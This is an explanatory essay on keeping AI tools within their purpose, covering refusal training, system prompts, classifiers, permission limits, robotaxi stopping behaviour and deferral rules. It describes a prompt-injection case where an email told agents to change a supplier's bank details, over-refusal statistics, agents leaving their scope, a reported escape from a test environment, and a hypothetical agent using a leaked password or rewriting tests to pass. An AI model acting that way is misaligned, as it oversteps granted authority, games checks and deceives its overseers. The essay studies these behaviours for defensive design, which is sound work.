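Filtering training data suits cases where the developer wants to exclude a few subjects, such as how to make weapons. For a router assistant, the developer would have to exclude every subject but one, and the assistant would lose much of its command of ordinary language as a result. The developer also has to choose what to leave out before training, when it may not be obvious what the job needs. An assistant trained on no medical text might not understand why a customer with epilepsy urgently wants to stop a light from flashing.

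Unlearning is further training meant to remove knowledge from a model. In *Scoping LLMs*, Delcourt, Baek and colleagues consider it a poor fit for companies that build on someone else's general model, because those companies usually can't change what the model knows. They also warn that people can often recover knowledge that later training has suppressed. Retraining similarly restored an unwanted skill in some of the pruned parity networks.

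*No More, No Less* (2026) describes a way to weaken a model while it runs. It lowers the rank of the model's weight matrices, which is roughly the number of independent signals each can pass on. In a test of whether strings of brackets were balanced, a small model with moderately reduced rank still solved nearly all the easy cases but did much worse on the hard ones. A company could run easy jobs on a model weakened this way. But the method limits the difficulty of the tasks a model can do rather than their topic, so a weakened router assistant might lose the ability to diagnose a rare fault before the ability to write a limerick.

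### Training a model to decline other work

Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, compared several ways to make a model do some tasks and refuse all others. Besides a plain instruction, they tried four methods and one combination:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give correct answers to wanted requests and a fixed refusal to unwanted ones.
- Preference training shows the model an answer and a refusal for each request, and trains it to favour the right one.
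- Circuit breakers change the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers into which it converts text. Training keeps the representations of wanted requests close to what they were and turns those of unwanted requests perpendicular to their original direction, so the model can't process them normally.
- A probe leaves the model alone. It is a small separate network that reads the model's internal representations and decides whether to accept the request.

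The table gives results for Mistral-7B, a small model. In one test, the wanted tasks were six kinds of language work, such as summarising. In the other, they were mathematics and programming. The unwanted requests counted are of kinds that the model had not been trained to refuse.

| Method | Language work: wanted requests refused | Language work: unwanted requests refused | Maths and programming: wanted requests refused | Maths and programming: unwanted requests refused |
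|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Instruction only | 10% | 42% | 16% | 28% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 28% | 0% | 52% |
| Preference training | 1% | 54% | 1% | 78% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 79% | 16% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 54% | 26% | 64% |
| Probe | 19% | 91% | 4% | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning rarely blocked legitimate work, but it generalised badly. The model refused at least 95% of unwanted requests of the kinds it had trained on and only 28% or 52% of those of new kinds. KataGo also generalised badly to new variations of an attack. Fine-tuning worked much better with more varied examples of unwanted requests. Such examples are usually easy to collect, so Yunis and colleagues recommend starting with fine-tuning and a probe. Circuit breakers worked well with less varied examples but were hard to tune, and a small change in the number of training steps could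 greatly alter the results.

Fine-tuning also made the model better at its job. On the language work, the fine-tuned model scored 0.46 out of 1, compared with 0.25 for the model with only an instruction. Training a model to stay within its scope can therefore improve its performance when the same training teaches the job. These scores are averages across tasks with widely different results, and the models are small ones from 2024 or earlier, so the methods may rank differently on a current model.

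### Steering activations

Activation steering adds a chosen list of numbers to a model's internal representations, also called activations, as the model runs. This pushes the model's behaviour in a particular direction without changing its weights.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering to Say No*, used this method on models that answer questions about pictures. They ran a model on questions outside the permitted subject, once as written and once followed by the start of a refusal, such as "Sorry". They used the average difference between the two sets of activations as a direction for refusal. If two of the activations averaged 2 and 5 without the refusal and 6 and 4 with it, the direction would be +4 and −1.

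Pushing every question in that direction makes a model refuse everything, so the researchers trained a small extra network to decide how far to push each one. Including the part of the training that protects permitted questions cut refusals of those questions from 97% to 0.5%, while refusals of forbidden questions stayed at 95%.

Across four models and six subjects, the steered models refused between 79.5% and 99.5% of out-of-scope questions, as judged by people. They wrongly refused between 0% and 10.5% of in-scope questions, most often in mathematics. Models given only instructions refused at most 28.5% of out-of-scope questions. Fine-tuning was erratic. One fine-tuned model, restricted to art theory, refused 98% of out-of-scope questions but also 46.5% of in-scope ones. However, it had only 200 training examples of each kind, which is a harsh test of fine-tuning.

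The main practical drawback of steering is that it requires reading and changing a model's activations, which a company usually can't do if it rents the model through an online service. A company that runs its own model can, but it has to repeat the procedure for each model and each purpose.

### Instructions

The easiest restriction to apply is a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote system prompts for 21 single-purpose assistants, including one for a bank and one for medical appointments. Each prompt set out the assistant's role, what it should and shouldn't do, and how to answer a request outside its scope. The researchers tested 20 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, in all 21 roles.

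Each assistant received 50 legitimate questions in English and 3,351 plainly off-topic ones from a general-knowledge exam. It also received versions of the off-topic questions altered to look relevant to its job. The researchers repeated the tests in Chinese and Hindi and found the same weaknesses.

A model's score is the harmonic mean, 2*AR*/(*A* + *R*), of *A*, the percentage of legitimate questions it accepted, and *R*, the average of its refusal rates for plain and disguised off-topic questions. Qwen-3 235B accepted 99.05% of legitimate questions and refused 99.32% of the plain off-topic ones and 28.70% of the disguised ones. Its average refusal rate was 64.01%, so its score was 2 × 99.05 × 64.01/(99.05 + 64.01) = 77.77%. A model that accepted everything would score zero instead of the 50% that an ordinary average would give it.

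The table shows some of the English results. Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are closed models that the researchers added for comparison.

| Model | Legitimate questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81% | 95.14% | 95.24% | 97.45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76% | 99.90% | 99.19% | 97.09% |
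| GPT-5 | 99.05% | 98.38% | 63.35% | 89.04% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.14% | 99.91% | 76.44% | 79.96% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.05% | 99.32% | 28.70% | 77.77% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.32% | 80.42% | 35.82% | 73.33% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.62% | 69.73% | 4.21% | 53.93% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 99.52% | 25.47% | 1.62% | 23.84% |

On average, the 12 open-weight models in the main comparison failed to refuse 30% of the plain off-topic questions and 74% of the disguised ones. Three of the larger models, Llama-3.3 70B, Qwen-3 235B and Gemma-3 27B, failed to refuse 12% of the plain questions but 83% of the disguised ones.

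Mistral 24B had the highest score of those 12 models, but it also refused about 27% of legitimate questions. The better choice of model depends on what people ask. Suppose that of 1,000 requests to a company's assistant, 950 are legitimate, 40 are plainly off-topic and 10 are disguised. At the rates in the table, Mistral would answer about 2 off-topic requests and turn away 255 legitimate ones, while Qwen-3 235B would answer about 7 and turn away 9. In that case, most companies would be much better off with Qwen, despite its lower score.

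Reminding a model of its purpose can help a great deal. When the researchers added a line after each user message telling the model to return to its system prompt, Llama-3.3 70B's score rose from 54% to 95%, and it still accepted 98% of legitimate questions. But the same reminder cut acceptance of legitimate questions from 74% to 37% for Gemma-3 27B and from 97% to 57% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller closed model. In Hindi, Mistral 24B's acceptance fell from 67% to 19%. Asking the model to restate the request in its simplest form before answering produced smaller gains for most models but usually blocked fewer legitimate requests. Companies therefore need to test a reminder on their own model and in their customers' languages before relying on it.

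The researchers also tried activation steering on three small models. Steering raised the score in every case they report, but an appointment assistant built on Ministral 8B accepted only 65% of legitimate questions, down from 77%.

One failure also made others more likely. Llama-3.3 70B, acting as a human-resources assistant, normally refused 69% of disguised off-topic requests. After it answered one, it refused only 3% of the next ones in the same conversation, and its refusal rate for plainly off-topic requests fell from almost 100% to 53%. A provider could limit this by starting a new conversation after any off-topic answer it detected, though the customer would then have to explain the problem again.

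In nearly all these tests, a system prompt was enough to keep the best models of 2025, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on topic. But declining an exam question is easy compared with staying in scope while pursuing a goal. *ScopeBench* (2026) gave eight models agentic tasks with a stated scope. When the models could reach the goal only by leaving that scope, they did so in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model. Models with very similar capabilities differed significantly in how well they stayed in scope. The study is a pilot and its figures for individual models are provisional, but even the lowest rate is too high for an agent that can spend money or delete files.

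### Input classifiers

A company can also use a separate program, called a classifier, to reject off-topic requests before they reach the model. The company can test the classifier on its own and replace it without changing the model.

Delcourt and colleagues built a classifier for two small Llama models that were supposed to answer only science and mathematics questions. Like the probe that Yunis and colleagues tested, it read the model's activations. It blocked nearly all questions on other subjects, so the models' accuracy on those subjects fell to 5% or less, as intended. Accuracy on science and mathematics also fell, by 6.5% for the larger model and 18% for the smaller. Instructions either had almost no effect or made both models worse at everything.

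A classifier that serves several departments has to sort requests as well as reject them. *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing* (Šléher et al., 2026) tests whether a small model can send questions about law, finance and healthcare to the right expert system and turn away everything else. As in *OffTopicEval*, the score is a harmonic mean, so a router can't score well by refusing or accepting everything.

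### Limits on tools and permissions

All the restrictions so far, except removing knowledge and weakening the model, depend on a model or classifier recognising an unwanted request. Limits on permissions work even when the model or classifier misses one. If the router assistant has no connection to the billing system, it can't issue a refund, whatever a customer persuades it to write. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means giving a program only the authority its job requires.

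Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, measured the drawbacks of this using AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks, such as paying a bill, while reading material that contains attackers' hidden instructions. The agent ran on seL4, a small operating-system core whose main security properties are mathematically proven. The experiment compared letting the agent call every function in the benchmark with having seL4 block every function the current task didn't need.

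| Measure | All functions | Only the functions needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tasks completed without an attack | 68% | 58% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 46% | 43% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 48% | 7% |

Neither drop in completed tasks was statistically significant. But the test without attacks had only 37 tasks, each run three times, so it could easily have missed a real loss of several percentage points. Some tasks may have failed because the model still saw the full list of functions and tried to use ones it no longer had. Hiding those functions might reduce the loss.

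Alhindi acknowledges that the experiment was also a best case, because the permissions came from the benchmark's own solution to each task. A real designer has to grant them before knowing what the user will ask. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, an old and fairly weak model, and a stronger one might lose fewer tasks.

Every attack that still succeeded used only functions the task needed. About half used the payment function to send money to the attacker. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends limits on which tools the agent can see, which it may use at each step, what inputs it may give them, how much data they return, and how much authority the agent may pass to other agents. A rule that allowed payments only to approved suppliers would have stopped many of the remaining attacks, but it would delay the first payment to every new supplier.

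Agents that each have few permissions can still be dangerous together. Alhindi built a team of agents to pay a firm's invoices. Only one agent read email, and a different one made payments. A malicious email contained an instruction for any AI assistant to change a supplier's bank details. The instruction passed from agent to agent, and in 7 of 40 runs the coordinating agent changed the account. Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a simple program that extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier, and no agent changed an account in the next 40 runs. The team could no longer respond to anything else a supplier wrote, which matters little for invoices but would make a customer-service agent useless.

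When an agent's tasks vary, someone or something must decide which permissions each one needs. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested classifiers that read a task description and choose from 15 permissions. A small classifier trained for the purpose withheld at least one necessary permission on 21% of 100 test tasks and granted an unnecessary one on 23%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general model with a few examples in its prompt, withheld a necessary permission on 11% and granted an unnecessary one on 42%. Neither classifier, at any setting, met the standard Noyan had set in advance for a usable system, which was to withhold a necessary permission on fewer than 10% of tasks while keeping precision, roughly the share of granted permissions that were needed, at 90% or more.

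A task may not have a single correct set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found that about 30% to 33% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's office services, had more than one smallest sufficient set. For example, an agent could read either a calendar or some emails to find out when a colleague is free. Each choice exposes different information, so the paper recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access.

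Asking the user to approve each action is less safe than it sounds. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that users accepted about 93% of such requests. Some of those approvals were surely correct, but a person who says yes that often may have stopped reading the requests.

Tu and Tu instead trained a small model to use no more authority than a task needs. After training, it finished the task safely in 98% of test runs, up from 64%, and used excess authority in 0.8%, down from 4.6%. In this case, restraint came with better performance. But these figures come from the best of three training runs. On a smaller test, models from the other two finished the task safely about 86% of the time. Tu and Tu present the training as an addition to permission limits, because a trained habit can still fail.

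Restrictions seem to hinder an agent more when nobody can foresee its steps. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests defences against hidden instructions on less predictable tasks. All the defences built around GPT-4o sharply reduced the number of tasks it completed, and most blocked too much. The best-defended model completed 53.4% of these tasks, compared with about 80% on AgentDojo. *Permission Denied* (2026) ran 12 coding agents under increasingly strict company security policies and found that the effect on performance and cost varied by model, so a company that tightens its policy can't assume another company's results will apply to its own agent.

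Permissions suit rules that a program can check, such as whether an account is on a list. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect what each person is authorised to do, similarly recommends that software enforce the denials that can be checked this way and that developers train models to stop failing on authorised requests. The software also has to work, and Alhindi notes that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment through a flaw in the only program that connected it to the outside.

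### Limits on place and conditions

The shallowest kind of restriction limits where, when or how much a system operates without changing the system itself. California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving was one example. A software company can similarly run an agent only on a copy of its database, only during office hours, or only up to a daily spending limit.

Waymo's experience showed that such limits are quick to impose but block useful work. They are easy to check, but they do nothing about mistakes inside the permitted area.

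A fixed limit can also become wrong as conditions change. Suppose the village fits its pump with a timer that limits it to 10 hours a day. A new pump delivers 20 cubic metres an hour, so the village can still get 200 a day, enough for its busiest days. Once wear has cut the output to 14 an hour, the village can get only 140 a day. The controller could make up the difference by running the pump for just over 14 hours, but the timer prevents it. Designers therefore need to set such limits for the worst conditions in which the tool must still do its job, and review them as the equipment ages.

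### Useful requests just outside the stated purpose

Tests of scope usually use clear cases. In *OffTopicEval*, all three annotators agreed that the legitimate questions were in scope, and the plain off-topic ones came from an exam. Real customers ask many questions that fall between the two. A router customer may want to know how to reconnect a printer, whether an outage has affected the whole street, or how to cancel the contract. None of these is strictly about the router, but the provider would probably want the assistant to help with at least the first two.

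Delcourt and colleagues expect such grey areas to remain a problem. One of their examples is whether quantum uncertainty is compatible with divine omniscience, a question that belongs to both physics and theology. A more accurate classifier wouldn't settle whether a physics tutor should answer it, because the tutor's purpose leaves that unclear.

Designers can compare the consequences of answering a request with those of refusing it. Suppose the probability is *p* that the company would want its assistant to answer. Compared with refusing, answering gains *G* if the company would want an answer and loses *L* if it wouldn't. The assistant should answer when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, or when *p* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*).

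If helping with the printer saves a $2 phone call, and an unwanted answer wastes 5 cents of computing, the assistant should answer whenever *p* is above about 2.4%. If an appointment assistant is asked about the dose of a medicine, an unwanted answer might cost $1,000 on average. With the same $2 gain, it should answer only if *p* is above 99.8%. The right responses to the two requests are therefore opposite, even though both requests may be equally far from the wording of the assistant's purpose.

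Lei and colleagues take a stricter view. They argue that an agent which answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control and may have weaker safeguards against serious violations. They found that one failure led to more, which partly supports this. But the later requests in that experiment were also harmless exam questions, so the result doesn't show that a model which helps with a printer is more likely to reveal somebody's bank balance.

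Keeping to the topic doesn't prevent bad answers either. Delcourt and colleagues mention that users got a car dealer's chatbot to write computer programs, and that New York City's MyCity chatbot gave false information about tenants' rights. The dealer mostly wasted some money, but the city's chatbot did more harm, even though it was answering the kind of question it was meant for.

Developers' published rules for their models also leave room for judgement. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells them to be helpful by default when a company's instructions neither cover nor exclude a request, and to judge what fits the spirit of those instructions. For example, an assistant for one software product can usually answer a general coding question. OpenAI's Model Spec says more generally that a model should consider the intent behind its instructions as well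 as their literal wording.

Under both sets of rules, a company can still narrow the scope explicitly. Under Anthropic's, the model should then tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere. An instruction to help with one router therefore has a different effect from an instruction to help with that router and nothing else. A provider that writes the second to block requests for poetry may also turn away the customer with the printer. It would do better to list the related requests it welcomes and the few it must exclude.

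## What should a tool do at the edge of its scope?

A provider can decide in advance whether its router assistant should help with printers. It is harder to decide what a tool should do when a situation is clearly part of its job but may be beyond its ability. For example, a driverless taxi might detect cones ahead but be unable to determine whether the lane is closed. It can carry on, slow down and leave more room, edge forward for a better view, ask a person, or stop.

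Stopping is usually the safe choice for software that reads scans, because a doctor can read the scan instead. But a moving machine has to choose where to stop, and that can take as much understanding of the situation as continuing to drive.

### Stopping takes competence too

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next from investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The taxi braked late, hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her with its left front wheel. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it set off again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

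The pull-over was a safety feature, triggered because the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which clearing the lane might make sense. A side camera had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them. The car eventually stopped because one of its wheels was slipping; otherwise it might have gone on for up to 100 feet. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over.

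One of the investigation reports concedes that an attentive human driver would have known about the impact and checked before driving on. Koopman recommends that after any collision, a car wait briefly for remote staff before moving. He suspects Cruise chose otherwise partly because its cars had drawn heavy criticism for blocking traffic. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging.

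Cruise's car was trying to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) takes its definition from SAE J3016, the industry's standard terminology: a condition to which a person or an automated system may bring a vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't be completed. *Minimal risk condition*, from the British standards body BSI, specifies a stable, stopped condition and gives two examples. A car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might move to the hard shoulder, slow gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might have to halt at once.

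The word "minimal" in "minimal risk condition" is misleading, because the definition requires only that stopping reduce the risk. Koopman points out that some other action may carry less risk than stopping. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wants the definition to include a minimum standard, so that not every stop would count. Smith says a system that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs in a lower class of automation. Drafts of the UN's rules for driverless cars, which GlobalAutoRegs tracks, now use a more accurate name, "mitigated risk condition". But SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on those drafts, notes that the drafts don't require companies to report a stop in an unsafe place.

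A standard from ISO (2024), the international standards body, sets minimum requirements for how a car carries out such a manoeuvre. It leaves out the decision to start one, because the industry hasn't agreed on how to classify the many situations that might call for it. That decision went wrong in the Cruise collision, where the car moved when it should have stayed where it was. Some of Waymo's cars made the opposite mistake in the San Francisco power cut, staying in intersections when they should have moved. A rule that always favoured moving, or always staying, would have failed in one of the two cases.

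### Chow's rule

A tool can decide whether to answer or abstain by comparing the expected loss from each. Let *e* be the loss from a wrong answer and *a* the loss from abstaining, which might mean passing the case to a person. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected loss from answering is (1 − *p*)*e*. The tool should answer when this is less than *a*, that is, when *p* is greater than 1 − *a*/*e*. Engineers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters.

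If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.1 for abstaining, the tool should answer only when its confidence exceeds 0.9. At a confidence of 0.95, the average penalty for answering is 0.05, half the penalty for abstaining, but at 0.8 it rises to 0.2, which is twice the penalty for abstaining.

The same comparison works for the taxi and its cones. Let *q* be the probability that the lane is closed, and suppose that:

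- carrying on costs $1,000 if the lane is closed and nothing if it is open, or $1,000*q* on average
- slowing down costs $1 in lost time, plus $200 if the lane is closed, or $1 + $200*q*
- asking a person, who always answers correctly, costs $5 in wages and delay
- stopping costs $20 in delay to the passenger and other traffic.

The taxi should carry on if *q* is below 0.125%, slow down if it is between 0.125% and 2%, and ask if it is above 2%. Stopping is never the best option while somebody can answer. If nobody can, the taxi should go slowly until *q* reaches 9.5% and stop above that. Edging forward for a better view is worthwhile if the value of the information outweighs the drawbacks of moving.

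### When the confidence is wrong

Chow's rule depends on *p* being accurate. Suppose the hospital's tumour-finding software reports a confidence of 0.95 on a large group of scans and is correct on 95% of them. With the costs above, 1,000 such scans cost 50 if the software answers and 100 if it abstains. After the hospital buys a new scanner, the software still reports 0.95 but is correct on only 75% of scans. Answering now costs 250 per 1,000 scans and abstaining still costs 100, but software following the rule would still answer.

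A higher confidence threshold may not fix this. If the new scanner's grain looks like a tumour, the software may be most confident about the scans it gets wrong. Learning after deployment with a method like Tent could make this worse by raising the software's confidence in wrong answers above the threshold.

Designers can add a separate detector that estimates how much each input differs from the training data. One simple method converts each image into a list of numbers and measures the distance from a new image's list to the nearest one from the training set. If the distance exceeds a set limit, the software abstains, even if its confidence score is high. The detector needs no labelled examples from a new scanner, so it can work from the scanner's first day of use.

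However, the detector can only pick up differences in the input. If doctors revise their criteria for malignancy, it will miss the change because the images look the same as before. If the hospital begins to take sicker patients, each scan may look ordinary, although tracking the mix of results over several weeks might reveal the shift. The detector also can't judge whether a difference matters. It may flag a new hospital logo in the corner of every image but miss a faint artefact that resembles a tumour.

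False alarms can also outnumber real ones. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 scans are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It will flag 90 unfamiliar scans and 495 familiar ones, so about 85% of its alarms are false, and it still misses 10 unfamiliar scans. Raising the limit on distance would reduce the false alarms, but the detector would miss more unfamiliar scans.

Another weakness is that a tool can mistake a new situation for a familiar one and so proceed without caution. This happened in the Cruise collision. Just before the impact, the car's software had lost track of the pedestrian but detected something in the road ahead. It braked because the object might be a person, which is a good response to an unidentified object. After the impact, though, the software classified the event as a side impact, a familiar category, and acted on that.

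### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives direct evidence of whether language models abstain when they should. It tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and models may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

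The leading models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, GPT-6.2 Sol guessed 55% of the time and GPT-6.2 Astra 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). OpenAI's newer flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, thus guesses more than GPT-6 Astra, the model it replaced. GPT-6 Astra had brought the rate down from 92% to 51% on an earlier version of the test (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

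The rates also depend on the settings and the questions. Carbon's rate is only 4% at medium reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon's rate was 15% on the earlier version.

A model with a high guessing rate can still give few wrong answers, because a more accurate model has fewer questions to guess on. The table applies Chow's penalties to 100 questions, counting each error as 1. The numbers of wrong answers follow from the published accuracy, guessing rates and overall scores, and partial answers count as abstentions.

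| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Total cost if abstaining costs 0.1 | Total cost if abstaining costs 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 7 | 27 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 8 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 19 | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 13 | 17 |

Argon is the best of the four when the penalty for abstaining is small, even though it gets the fewest questions right. Fable 5.2 overtakes it once abstaining is more than about a quarter as bad as an error. Artificial Analysis's overall score adds a point for a correct answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, which makes abstaining half as bad as an error. A hospital would probably set the penalty for abstaining much lower, so the model at the top of the ranking may not be the one it should choose.

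Models have improved quickly on this measure. When the test began in November 2025, the best overall scores were slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Fable 5.2 now scores 67, on a version with harder questions. But recalling facts from memory is different from answering customers with a manual to hand, so the internet provider should test its router assistant on questions the manual doesn't answer and count how often it makes up an answer.

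### Learning when a person would do better

Chow's rule gives every abstention the same penalty, even though the person who takes over will find some cases easy and others hard. In learning to defer, developers train a model on cases with both the correct answer and a person's answer. The model has one extra output, "defer". During training, it incurs a penalty for its own mistakes when it answers, and for the person's mistakes when it defers, plus a penalty for using the person's time.

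Let *p* be the probability that the model is right about a particular case, *m* the probability that the person is right, and *c* the loss from asking the person, on a scale where an error is a loss of 1. The model should defer when *m* − *p* exceeds *c*. Suppose *c* is 0.02. On a blurred scan, the software has a 0.85 chance of being right and the radiologist has a 0.80 chance. Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.9 would pass the scan to the radiologist, but the software should keep it. On a scan of a patient with an unusual implant, the software's chance is 0.92 and the radiologist's is 0.99. Chow's rule would have the software answer, but it should defer.

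A model trained this way can also specialise. If radiologists almost never miss large tumours, a small model can devote its capacity to the faint ones they miss and defer to them on the rest.

The method needs records of people's answers to many cases, and those records go out of date. Radiologists change jobs, and those who see only the scans the software defers may do worse, because every scan they see is now difficult. The estimates of *p* and *m* also come from the training data, so a new scanner can make either wrong.

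### Asking for help before an irreversible mistake

Learning to defer relies on past cases, but a tool in a new environment has none, and some mistakes can't be undone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two untried actions, one leading to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. The agent can't tell beforehand which is which, so it has to guess unless it has a mentor to ask.

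Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied how often an agent needs to ask for help. At each step, their agent receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates the right action. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to make the product of these probabilities nearly as high as the mentor's. It must also become self-sufficient, so that the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero.

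The paper first proves that an agent that asks its mentor for help too rarely cannot, in general, avoid catastrophe. Imagine that the possible inputs form a line divided into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section reveals nothing about the next. An agent that asks too rarely has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, and over enough time catastrophe becomes almost certain, even though the mentor would have avoided it completely.

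Their positive result concerns an agent that keeps a set of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that have agreed with the mentor. It usually follows a policy drawn from this set. It asks occasionally at random, and whenever the present input is too far from any earlier one for which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. Over time, both the gap between the agent's safety and the mentor's and the rate of asking approach zero, under these assumptions:

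- An action that the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in similar situations.
- The mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. For some classes, the inputs must also be somewhat random, so that an adversary can't choose them exactly.
- The mentor always answers, and answers before the agent has to act.

The guarantee depends on how safe the mentor is. The paper suggests that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for the job.

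The agent may also take a very long time to become self-sufficient. The paper's upper limit on how often the agent asks for help shrinks roughly in proportion to *T* raised to the power −1/(4*n* + 2), where *T* is the number of steps and *n* is how many numbers describe each input. Halving that limit takes 64 times as many steps when *n* is 1, and more than 4 trillion times as many when *n* is 10. An actual agent might need far less help than the limit allows, but the result doesn't guarantee it.

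The 2025 paper extends the result to agents that change their surroundings and must earn a high reward as well as avoid catastrophe. It compares the agent with a mentor who started from the same place. An agent that falls into a trap therefore counts as a failure, even though it could still meet the weaker standard of asymptotic optimality.

### What asking costs

No company has a mentor who always answers in time. Suppose 200 machines each ask for help once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. That is 100 minutes of work an hour, so two operators could handle the average load. But requests sometimes bunch together by chance, even when they arrive independently. Under standard queueing assumptions, the average wait would be more than a minute with two operators and about 7 seconds with three.

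If requests rise twentyfold, they create 2,000 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep about 33 operators busy without a break. Chance alone would almost never produce such a rise, because independent requests averaging 200 an hour typically vary by only about 14. It happens when one event affects many machines at once, such as the power cut that created Waymo's backlog of confirmation requests. If all 200 machines send a request at the same moment, three operators need 33 minutes to answer them all.

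This also weakens the argument for a rule that a tool should ask whenever an input is unfamiliar. A condition that is new to one machine in a fleet is often new to all of them, so the rule produces the most requests at the worst time.

A company can keep extra staff on call, but that means paying about 30 people to be available for an event that may happen once a year. It may do better to recognise the requests' common cause and send one answer to every machine, though a mistake in that answer would then reach the whole fleet. It can also sort the requests so that a car in an intersection gets an answer before one at the kerb. Smith has noticed inadequate sorting systems across the industry, and warns that a poor one can cause delays that grow well beyond what the staff shortage would explain.

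The penalty for abstaining in Chow's rule should rise with the length of the queue for operators. If it is 0.1 when operators are free and 0.4 when they are overwhelmed, the confidence a tool needs to act alone falls from 0.9 to 0.6. A driverless taxi would then take more risks in unusually difficult conditions, so its designers might prefer that it slow down or park early instead.

Sometimes no answer comes. Smith points out that a power cut could also have taken down the wireless network, or that the cars might have rejected everything the remote staff recommended. Every request therefore needs a time limit and a default, which for the village pump is the float switch. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* describes such a default in the UN rules, which require the car to bring itself to a mitigated risk condition if the person who is supposed to take over doesn't respond.

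## Does a tool that adapts well tend to exceed its purpose?

When a tool can't finish a job by the usual route, it can stop, ask a person or look for another route. The better it adapts, the more routes it will find, and some may lie outside the limits its designers intended. Several writers on AI risk conclude that a tool that adapts well will also tend to exceed its purpose. Others think designers can build a tool that adapts well and still keeps to its purpose. Tests of AI agents in 2026 provide some evidence on who is right.

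### The argument in premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Coping with an unexpected condition means finding a new means to the same end.
2. A search for means ignores any limit that it doesn't represent or doesn't value.
3. Designers can't state every limit, because they can't foresee every means.
4. Therefore, a tool that adapts better will breach more of its intended limits.

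A system represents a limit if it has information about the limit. It values the limit if it will accept a worse result to respect it.

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair the program that produces its weekly sales report. To test the repair, the agent needs to read a database table, but it doesn't have permission. The agent could write to the administrator and wait, or test the repair on invented data. It could also use a password that someone left in an old file, read last night's backup, or rewrite the test so that it always passes.

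The first premise fits this agent, which can run almost any command, but it fits many other tools less well. The village pump controller can cope with wear in many ways, all of which involve only running the pump. A tool can also cope by using a buffer or a fallback. Even the coding agent copes, in a sense, if it reports the missing permission and stops. The premise therefore applies mainly to tools with an open-ended set of actions, and designers decide whether a tool has one.

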